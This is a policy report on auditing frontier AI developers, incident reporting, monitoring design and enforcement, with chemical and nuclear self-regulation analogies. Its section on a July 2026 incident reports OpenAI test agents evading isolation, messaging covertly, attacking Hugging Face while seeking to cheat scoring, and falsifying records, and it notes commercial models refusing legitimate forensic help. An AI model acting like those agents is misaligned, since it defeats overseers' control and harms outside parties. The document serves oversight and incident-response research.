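Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's summary of these terms. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of print, but it also makes interviews least useful when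 there is no other evidence, which is when auditors need them most. For example, if an engineer says that a manager discouraged her from reporting a problem, there may be no document to prove it, and OpenAI has little reason to confirm it.

METR has considerable freedom at OpenAI, but only within one reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, which can also teach it to cheat. METR will choose what to look for in the run's records and can test versions of the model saved during it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work more than assessment, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

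Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

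The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because some of the worst risks may appear before release. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to it. This helps if the committee is willing to overrule OpenAI's executives, but outsiders cannot easily judge whether it is.

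Altman had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that safety researchers complained the programme fell far short of that. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but adds that OpenAI chose credible partners and acted voluntarily.

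Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) disputes the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and the lack of a veto partly answers the objection about independence. The objection about authority still stands, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

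### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's largest completed investigation inside Anthropic examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If models help build better models, which then help build still better ones, AI could advance faster than the work of making it safe. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

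According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data. METR did most of this work before Anthropic announced the October terms.

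METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
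| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The last figure is a reason for caution. METR says it could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the index exaggerates the acceleration.

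METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Taken as a simple share of the increase, 80% would mean that other factors, such as more computing power, had raised Anthropic's rate of progress to about 1.2 times its old level, and that AI had raised it from there to 2 times.

Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who saw only the released models could argue that they made one large jump and otherwise improved at the old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not merely confirming what it already believed.

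Readers can check only part of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

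On the same day, METR published a check on a claim Anthropic had already made publicly. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

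METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody could have found the understatement from the public report alone, because it came from how Anthropic had summarised its private figures. But the review appeared almost four months after the date it assessed, by which time Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, so an audit meant to trigger precautions would have to be faster.

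Anthropic moved some way towards METR's view. In an amended share prospectus on 10 November, it said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not release the missing evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. Anthropic refused a week later. Replying for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

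Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could speed up every developer. But that is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, and a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. Anthropic could still worry that a committee would leak the report or that other legislatures would make the same request.

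METR was willing to fault a company that hosts its staff, which is some evidence of independence. The evidence would be stronger if METR's main conclusion had not supported what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already saying in public. He had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research.

On the AVERI scale, the assessment falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The eleven weeks of work, the interviews and the data on unreleased models are typical of AAL-2. However, METR studied one question, while an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's safety practices more broadly, including whether staff follow the release procedure. Many of the figures also came from Anthropic, whereas AAL-2 auditors are supposed to rely mainly on evidence they gather directly. A determined company could have deceived METR, as it could any auditor working below AAL-3. The scale describes the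 auditor's confidence, and readers of a heavily redacted report have reason to be less confident.

### What a consortium would add

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their evaluators and negotiated their own terms. The White House accord could produce six such arrangements, because it only requires each signatory to hire an external auditor by the end of December. A consortium could replace them with one contract based on AEF-1, an evaluation standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers matters such as conflicts of interest. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe its working conditions.

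The common contract could rule out vetoes and give every company the same period, perhaps 30 days, to correct facts and repair dangerous faults. It could let auditors publish what employees say, without names, when several of them independently say the same thing. It could also give the final decision on redactions to specialists on the consortium's staff instead of the company. They would read the full report and decide whether each passage was a trade secret or merely embarrassing. They could keep the complete text for regulators, but could not show it to the other member companies.

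Results would also become comparable. METR now works inside both companies, but it has studied the speed of research at Anthropic and will study the behaviour of one training run at OpenAI, so nobody can use the two studies to judge which company is more dangerous. A consortium could put the same question to every member in the same month, much as METR did with four companies early in 2026. It might then publish a range, such as "AI speeds up research at the members by between 1.5 and 2.5 times". The public would learn a good deal, and each company would reveal less about itself, but if the consortium had only a few members, rivals might guess whose figure was whose.

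At present, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can hire a different evaluator next time, agree on a narrower scope, or turn down a particular researcher. If the consortium assigned the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, and wrote the scope into the common contract, the developer could no longer switch evaluators or narrow the scope. The consortium's staff could decide whether an objection to a particular researcher was justified.

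Common terms could still be worse than the best current ones. If the members agreed on OpenAI's rule for Transluce, METR might lose the right to publish findings about Anthropic's unreleased models. The contract should therefore set minimum terms and let any company offer its auditors better ones.

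## Monitoring between audits and reporting incidents

A developer can change its product within days of an audit, and a model still in training changes all the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged unauthorised messages more and more often during the run, so auditors who tested an early version could honestly have reported no problem.

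Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", under which a certificate would lapse or drop a grade when a condition it depends on changed materially. Similarly, an approved organisation in aviation must apply for an amendment if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. For live certification to work in AI, somebody outside the company has to learn of the changes promptly.

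### Three kinds of monitoring

No consortium yet collects this kind of data from frontier developers. One that did could divide the work by how fast things change.

| Kind | What the developer sends | How often | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Records of who can stop a release, waivers of safety rules, security tests and safety staffing | Every six months | The auditor sees the records, consortium staff the findings, and the public the result |
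| Review after an event | A notice of the change, the audit conclusions it affects and any new test results | Before a planned change; within days of an unplanned one | The auditor and a few consortium staff |
| Automated checks | Safeguard settings, rates of blocked requests, and alarms about internal agents | Hourly or daily | Software, then a duty officer if there is an alarm |

Scheduled reviews are most useful when auditors compare them with earlier ones. If managers waived a release rule once in the spring and six times in the autumn, the company's safety culture may be getting worse even though its written policy has not changed. Other consortium members should not see these records, because staffing and release decisions are commercially sensitive and sharing them would create antitrust problems.

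For reviews prompted by an event, Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about changes in advance, but they warn auditors not to overreact. The consortium could keep a short list of changes that always require notice: a new model, a weaker safeguard, or a new ability to act, such as internet access. Its staff would then have two working days to leave the certificate in place, ask for part of the audit to be repeated, or suspend the certificate.

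The consortium can run some automated checks itself by sending secret, dangerous requests from ordinary-looking accounts. Suppose a product normally gives unsafe answers to 0.1% of these requests, and a faulty update raises the rate to 1%. If the consortium sends 300 requests a day and sets its alarm to go off at two unsafe answers in a day, it has an 80% chance of catching the fault on the first day and a 96% chance within two days. The alarm will also go off about once a month when nothing has changed. An alarm set to go off at one unsafe answer would give a false alarm roughly every four days, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously.

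The consortium cannot use outside accounts to access models that only the developer's staff use, so it depends on the developer's own alarms or on embedded evaluators. It should also ask what share of its AI agents' work the developer monitors, because a company that monitors only a tenth of that work will have few alarms to report. Developers can share alarm counts and monitoring settings without sharing users' conversations.

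### A workable incident rule

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Companies share information continually, usually by choice, so that others can learn from it. They report to an authority after an event meets the definition of an incident. They respond to an incident to stop the damage. The Forum warns that a vague definition of an incident leads to inconsistent reports, while a very broad one makes serious cases hard to pick out.

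SAFA's founders plan to set reporting rules for developers, according to Li, but have not published any. A workable rule could, for example, require developers to report when a model gains access or takes an action that they had tried to prevent, when someone finds a repeatable way around the safeguards against a catastrophic danger, or when someone accesses a model's weights without permission. Developers would have to report these events even if nobody was hurt.

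| Grade | Example | First notice | Who gets it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning sign | An agent reaches the internet from a test that should have blocked it, and harms nobody | 7 days | The consortium's incident staff, who pass the lesson to members without naming the company | Yearly totals |
| 2. Serious | Agents take control of an important internal system, or a repeatable method defeats the safeguards on biological weapons | 72 hours | Also the company's auditor and the government's testing office | Named summary within 60 days |
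| 3. Severe | Agents break into another organisation, or somebody steals model weights | 24 hours | Also the police and, immediately, anyone affected | Short notice within 7 days; full report within 90 |

The reporting deadline would run from the moment any employee had good reason to suspect an incident. If it ran only from when executives reached a conclusion, the company could delay reporting by investigating slowly. The first notice could be a few lines on what happened, which model was involved and whether the danger continues. The company could explain the causes later, since the Forum points out that deadlines which assume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports. Two warning signs of the same kind within 90 days would count as a serious incident. The incident staff could delay publication for a month at a time, with written reasons, while a dangerous flaw remained unfixed.

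Outsiders could file reports too. If the incident staff then asked members whether their systems were involved, each member would have 24 hours to reply.

### What the law already requires

| Law or code | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
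| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |

The European code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

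California requires much less. According to the text of SB 53 on the legal site Counsel Stack, a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers send reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services or, when lives are in immediate danger, to a suitable authority such as the police. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary.

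The state laws' narrow definition of an incident matters more than their deadlines. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, so a company might not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was injured. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need a long investigation to find out whether these conditions are met, even though the purpose of a report is to start an investigation.

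### What the Forum's members share

Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another under an agreement that limits how a company may use a rival's information. The agreement permits nine uses, all tied to safety or security, including improving detection of attackers, developing new tests and strengthening safeguards. A member that learns how someone bypassed a competitor's filter may use the method to repair its own filter, but not to improve its product in other ways.

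According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged security flaws, sets of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The Forum has used some of this material to write guidance on questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It plans to try sharing with frontier companies outside the Forum. It says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures.

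The agreement is voluntary, which suits warnings that a company would never send to a regulator. The Forum is right that companies would share less if sharing a warning automatically created a legal duty to report it. But a consortium that relied only on this exchange would never hear about incidents that members preferred to keep quiet, and the victim of an attack may not be a member.

### Confidential reports in aviation

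In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no routine way to pass the warning to pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a confidential reporting system, which it soon handed to NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send NASA about 100,000 reports a year. NASA's staff remove the names, warn the authorities of urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database.

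The system also gives people a reason to report. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

An AI consortium could copy the separation between NASA and the FAA by keeping its incident staff apart from the people who decide on certificates and penalties. It could also require members not to punish an engineer who promptly reports having left a test environment open. Extending the same protection to companies would be a mistake, because a developer could harm an outsider and escape the consequences by reporting it. NASA receives so many reports that removing a reporter's name usually hides their identity.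 A report about an unreleased model might point to one team of eight people, so the consortium would have to withhold more detail.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

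OpenAI's technical report and its earlier statements show that staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The illustrative rule would have applied as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access | A grade 1 notice within a week |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing the same internal system; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | A grade 2 notice by 30 June, since this was the second warning |
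| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of that system; it made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July | Another grade 2 notice by 8 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it the weekend before | A question to every member, with answers by 17 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack and told Hugging Face | A grade 3 notice by 21 July |
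| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Already done |

The consortium would have had its first notice more than five weeks before the most serious part of the attack on Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July. That might not have prevented anything, because the on-call staff who saw no need to stop the test might not have reported it either, and the consortium's staff could have made the same misjudgement. But OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. An outside file containing both earlier notices would have made the connection easier to see. The company's auditor could also have asked for proof that the agents were contained before testing resumed.

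The question to members would probably have helped after the attack. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies found the link on 20 July by comparing evidence. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July, so searching OpenAI's records on 16 or 17 July might have stopped them two or three days sooner.

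Hugging Face first used commercial models to analyse the attack, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Consortium members could also fix this problem by agreeing on a list of vetted responders and giving them suitable access before the next emergency.

### Who investigated, and what METR found

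Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI ran its own investigation and had CrowdStrike, a security company, check its main findings. OpenAI (2026) announced in late July that it had also brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour.

Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Some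 had recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

The report's most important finding for monitoring is METR's estimate that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. The two accounts are hard to reconcile from what the organisations have published. Either way, a consortium should require developers to keep a second record that the agents cannot reach.

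METR did not establish whether OpenAI had acted properly. The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quoted Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode AI as saying that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still "an open question". OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR also had to rely on AI tools for much of the analysis, and said they were often unreliable.

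METR disclosed that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls during editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but any investigator who depends on companies' invitations will feel the same pressure.

A consortium could remove much of that pressure by making an investigation automatic after a severe incident and setting its scope in advance. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether training had rewarded the bad behaviour, and whether the developer's proposed fixes would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. The consortium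 should also ask who at the company saw the early warnings and what they did, which METR's scope left out.

California's law, SB 53, did not require a report on the break-in. A senior official in the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. In Europe, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but it is debatable whether that duty extended to an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

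### Spies, lawsuits and silence

A central file of unrepaired flaws in the most capable models would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. The consortium can reduce the damage from a theft by collecting and keeping less. A first notice doesn't need to include working instructions for an attack, which can stay on the developer's computers for incident staff to inspect. The consortium can also delete technical details once members have repaired the flaw. California already allows only officials with a specific need to see reports about internal models.

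Companies also have good reason to fear that a candid report will be used against them. After OpenAI's disclosure, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information, as described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer-protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A court can order a consortium to hand over a report even if the consortium has promised to keep it confidential.

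Congress could limit the use of incident reports in lawsuits. A 2005 American law lets hospitals send certain safety reports to approved organisations without making them available to people who sue, although the patients' original records remain available. An AI law could likewise protect the report but leave the underlying logs and emails open to courts and regulators. People harmed by a model could still sue, but they would have to rely on that evidence instead of the report. Protecting only reports filed on time would give companies a reason to meet the deadlines.

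Under-reporting is the hardest objection to answer, because nobody can count the incidents that companies don't disclose. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement. Mission Local notes that Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Arnold and Llerena add that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that report incidents attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. They also warn that if a duty to report arises only from a company's own risk assessments, the company may do fewer of them or do them badly.

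The consortium therefore needs sources besides the companies' reports. Auditors could read a random sample of logs and check that the company had reported any incidents they found. Employees could write directly to the incident staff, and Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers. Members would also have to monitor a minimum share of their agents' work, so that a company could not report fewer incidents by monitoring less. Penalties should be heavier for concealing an incident than for having one.

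Publishing each company's total of minor incidents would make the companies that monitor most carefully look worse, because they would find more incidents. The yearly report could instead combine the members' totals and state how much of their agents' work they monitored. The separate notices of serious and severe incidents would name the company. Readers could then see that if reports doubled in a year when monitoring also doubled, agents had not necessarily become more dangerous.

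## Making members comply

A failed audit or an incident report changes what a developer does only if ignoring it would cost more than acting on it. As a formula, a company complies when

*c* < *p* × *s* + *m*

Here *c* is the cost of complying, *p* the chance that somebody detects a breach, *s* the sanction, and *m* the value of the membership benefits the company would lose by breaking the rules. A company that breaks the rules often keeps those benefits until somebody detects the breach. In that case *m* also has to be multiplied by *p*, so a consortium that rarely detects breaches will deter few of them, however attractive membership is.

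### What skipping a 30-day test is worth

Suppose a developer has promised in its published safety framework to test each new frontier model for 30 days before release, and is tempted to skip the test. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The table uses a hypothetical company with the $17 billion of revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026. Nothing suggests that Anthropic plans to skip a test.

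| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 30 days | $5.5 billion | $17 billion × 30 ÷ 92 days |
| Sales lost by waiting | $554 million | Assumption: the new model would have added 10% to revenue, and customers do not make up the purchases later |
| Cost of waiting (*c*) | $277 million | Assumption: running the model would have used up half of those sales |
| Chance of detection (*p*) | 50% | Assumption |
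| Maximum fine (*s*) | $1 million | SB 53; assumption: one violation |
| Expected fine | $0.5 million | 50% × $1 million |

On these figures, waiting would cost the company about 550 times the expected fine, so the fine would deter it from skipping a test only if the test took less than 80 minutes.

The 10% revenue gain is a guess, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. If the new model would have added only 1% to revenue, waiting would still cost about 55 times the expected fine. If a court counted each of the 30 days as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $30 million, about a ninth of the cost of waiting under the 10% estimate.

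Legislators have considered larger penalties. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, limited penalties to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing cost $1 billion (another assumption), the limits would be $100 million and $300 million. With a 50% chance of detection, even the larger fine would not outweigh the cost of waiting.

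The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, the maximum fine is about $2 billion. That would be enough to deter a breach worth $277 million if the chance of detection were above roughly 14%. This assumes that the European Commission would impose the maximum, which regulators seldom do for a first offence.

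Better detection can substitute for heavier penalties. The sanction has to exceed $2.8 billion if auditors would catch one breach in ten, but $554 million is enough if they would catch half. Complying also costs less if rivals wait too. If waiting reduced sales by 2% of revenue instead of 10%, it would cost $55 million. A consortium is therefore easier to keep together when most members comply than when several have started to cheat.

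The threat of losing membership could be the main deterrent. With SB 53's fine and a 50% chance of detection, this company would run the test if losing its membership would cost it more than about $553 million. No existing AI body offers a membership worth close to that much.

The formula leaves out conscience and fear. Engineers may refuse to release an untested model, and executives may worry more about a disaster than about a fine. Those motives matter, but they tend to be weakest in the companies a consortium most needs to restrain.

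### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care as a condition of membership.

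The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. The pollution-prevention code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or merely by using less paper in its offices. Each year the company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

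In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked anyway. They matched data on each plant's size to the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

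They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the estimate. They averaged the plants' scores for each company and compared the yearly changes for members and non-members, allowing for differences such as company size and how well known the company was. To measure how well known a company was, they asked business students whether they recognised its name.

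Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members of the association, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after 1990. Non-members accounted for almost all of that acceleration, as members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

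King and Lenox were cautious about their finding that members improved more slowly. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they used a method that removes permanent differences between companies, though that method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, making them look dirtier. The study is good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed it down.

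The formula helps explain the result, since the sanction was effectively zero and members kept the benefits of belonging whether or not they cut pollution. Those benefits were greatest for poor performers, because the programme made them look the same to the public as good ones. A member sued over a leak could also cite the codes as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often shares the harm when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

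The association later made the programme stricter. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the codes with a management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Basta called the mandatory compliance and auditing that followed "remarkable". King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to use third-party checks and outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation. King also cites a federal report that credits the research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

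That is encouraging, but it comes from one of the researchers whose work prompted the reform. To be as well supported as the original finding, it would need the same comparison of members' and non-members' emissions for the years after certification began. For a new consortium, the better-supported lesson is the negative one about codes that let companies assess their own compliance.

### The nuclear operators' institute

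Every American nuclear operator belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, INPO's staff and experts from other companies review each plant. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that some 13,000 experts had taken part. According to the commission on the 2010 BP oil spill, a review takes five to six weeks, including two weeks studying the plant's data and two on site (quoted in the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes, 2011). The commission wanted something similar for offshore drilling.

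INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and keeps the grade private. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting that discusses the evaluations, so the head of a weak plant sits among colleagues who know its grade. Michael Morris, who ran the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at its two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal units.

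Operators also have money at stake in one another's safety. Under federal law, each buys private liability insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them pay a share, up to about $158 million per reactor. Reddy argues in a newsletter on insurance and AI that INPO emerged partly because operators realised they could have to pay for somebody else's negligence. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants and bases its premiums partly on INPO's grades.

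The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs all this up with its power to close a plant. Joseph Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO.

Rees also describes Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, where private pressure failed for years. After a review in late 1985, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low". According to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the reviewers had found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in the staff's work. In June 1986 the NRC imposed a $200,000 penalty for repeated errors by licensed operators. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

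INPO's Pate wrote again during the shutdown, on 11 January 1988, about the plant's "serious performance problems". Philadelphia Electric's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC later that month, adding that the company thought it raised "no new substantive issues". The president and the chairman both left that year. When the NRC let the plant restart, the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed.

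The fine was therefore at most half a percent of what the episode cost. Most of that cost came from repairs and from buying electricity while the plant was shut. INPO had identified the problem more than a year before the shutdown, but its criticism seems to have had much more influence once the company needed permission to reopen.

Rees judged INPO highly successful, but its effect on nuclear safety is hard to isolate. Every operator belongs, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and the NRC also changed its own rules after Three Mile Island. Some critics think the arrangement left too much to the industry. The watchdog group POGO quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure". Keeping INPO's grades private may make plant managers more candid, but it also denies people who live near a plant the most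 informed judgement of it.

### Which conditions AI shares

| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few enough members to watch one another | No, well over 100 | Yes, a few dozen | Yes, about six |
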